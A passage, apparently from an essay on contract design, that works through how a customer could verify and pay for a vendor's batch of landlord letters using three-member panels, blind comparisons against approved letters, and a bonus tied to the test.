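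Three members may not be much better than one. If each is right 80% of the time and they judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the two appointed members always vote for the side that chose them, the third decides every case alone, and the panel is right only 80% of the time. It would help if the contract hid which letters are in dispute by mixing in letters the customer has already accepted. The Remote Labor Index also relied on panels of three, but no money depended on their verdicts.

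Blind comparison turns judgment into a number that an outsider can check. The contract could require the vendor's letters to win at least 40 of 100 comparisons with letters that both sides have already approved, with judges who don't know which is which. Leaving ties aside, a vendor whose letters are as good as the approved ones has about a 2% chance of failing, and one whose letters would win only 30% of the time has about a 2% chance of passing. At ten minutes a comparison, the test would cost $750. Digital Divide Data, another vendor, advises customers to specify both an accuracy metric and the protocol for measuring it, and a blind comparison could serve as that protocol. Researchers have used such comparisons to test AI models, but none of the agreements discussed here uses one to decide whether a vendor gets paid.

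For the landlord letters, a contract might combine several of these terms. The customer pays $50 for each letter that passes a short check for hard failures, such as invented laws, and puts the remaining $10,000 into a bonus that depends on the blind comparison. A vendor that writes 1,000 letters like Response A gets most of its money but loses the bonus, and the customer can decline to order another batch. The vendor still has to trust whoever judges the comparison, so the contract should state how the two sides will choose the judges and who will pay them.
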